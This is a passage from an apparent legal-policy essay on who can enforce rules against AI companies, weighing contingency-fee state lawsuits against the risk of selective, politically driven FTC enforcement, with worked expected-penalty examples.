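States can also hire private law firms that work for a share of any money recovered. They did so against the tobacco industry in the 1990s, and a 1998 settlement was worth more than $200 billion over 25 years. Suppose a firm would get 20 percent of any recovery and sees a 25 percent chance of winning $100 million from an AI company. Its expected fee is $5 million, which would justify $3 million of work. If the state only wants an order requiring the company to test its chatbot, the firm would earn no fee, so the state has to use its own lawyers.

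Outside law firms therefore make both large and small states a greater threat to rich companies, but they help little with cases where the main benefit would be a change to the product. States can probably replace much of the federal government's power to punish wealthy developers for visible harm, unless Congress preempts their laws. They are much less able to replace routine inspections or to pursue small sellers who make false claims and have no money.

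### Selective enforcement

Another worry is that the president will use enforcement against his opponents and spare his friends. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets him fire FTC commissioners at will, so he can influence whom the agency pursues.

Suppose two AI companies could each earn $10 million from the same false claim, and each would face a 55 percent chance of a $20 million penalty. The expected penalty is $11 million, so both are deterred. Now suppose the chance rises to 90 percent for a company the president dislikes and falls to 20 percent for one he likes. The average chance is still 55 percent, so the number of cases might not change. But the favored company's expected penalty is now $4 million, so it can profit from lying. The disfavored company may also change lawful conduct, such as how its chatbot answers political questions, to reduce its risk of a penalty.

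An agency can change its priorities quickly and without a court's approval. Black and colleagues point out that before the CFPB rewrote its lending rule, it announced in a memo that it would stop examining lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone, which essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact. Lenders had built their testing programs around the examinations expected under the previous administration.

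The clearest warning sign in AI is the FTC's proposed policy on steered answers, which the White House ordered and critics expect the agency to apply selectively.

The evidence of actual favoritism is much thinner. The FTC's investigation of AI risks covers OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and its 6(b) study of companion chatbots included xAI. Proving favoritism would require showing that an agency pursued only one of two companies that behaved similarly, without a good legal reason for treating them differently. Nobody appears to have shown that in a case about an AI product.

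Defenders of presidential control can also argue that every agency has to choose its targets, and that voters can at least remove a president who chooses badly. Independence did not keep politics out of the FTC, whose commissioners split along party lines over Rytr. These are good reasons not to treat the old system as neutral, but they make a weaker case for relying on elections as a safeguard, because voters cannot judge confidential decisions they never learn about.

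State attorneys general of both parties are a partial check, since the president cannot fire them. They can sue a company that the FTC has spared, but they cannot stop the FTC from harassing one that the president dislikes. The main protection for a company in that position is that the FTC must ask a court to enforce a demand for documents. Fighting the demand in court takes money and a willingness to oppose the government, which Anthropic or OpenAI might have but a company the size of DoNotPay probably would not.
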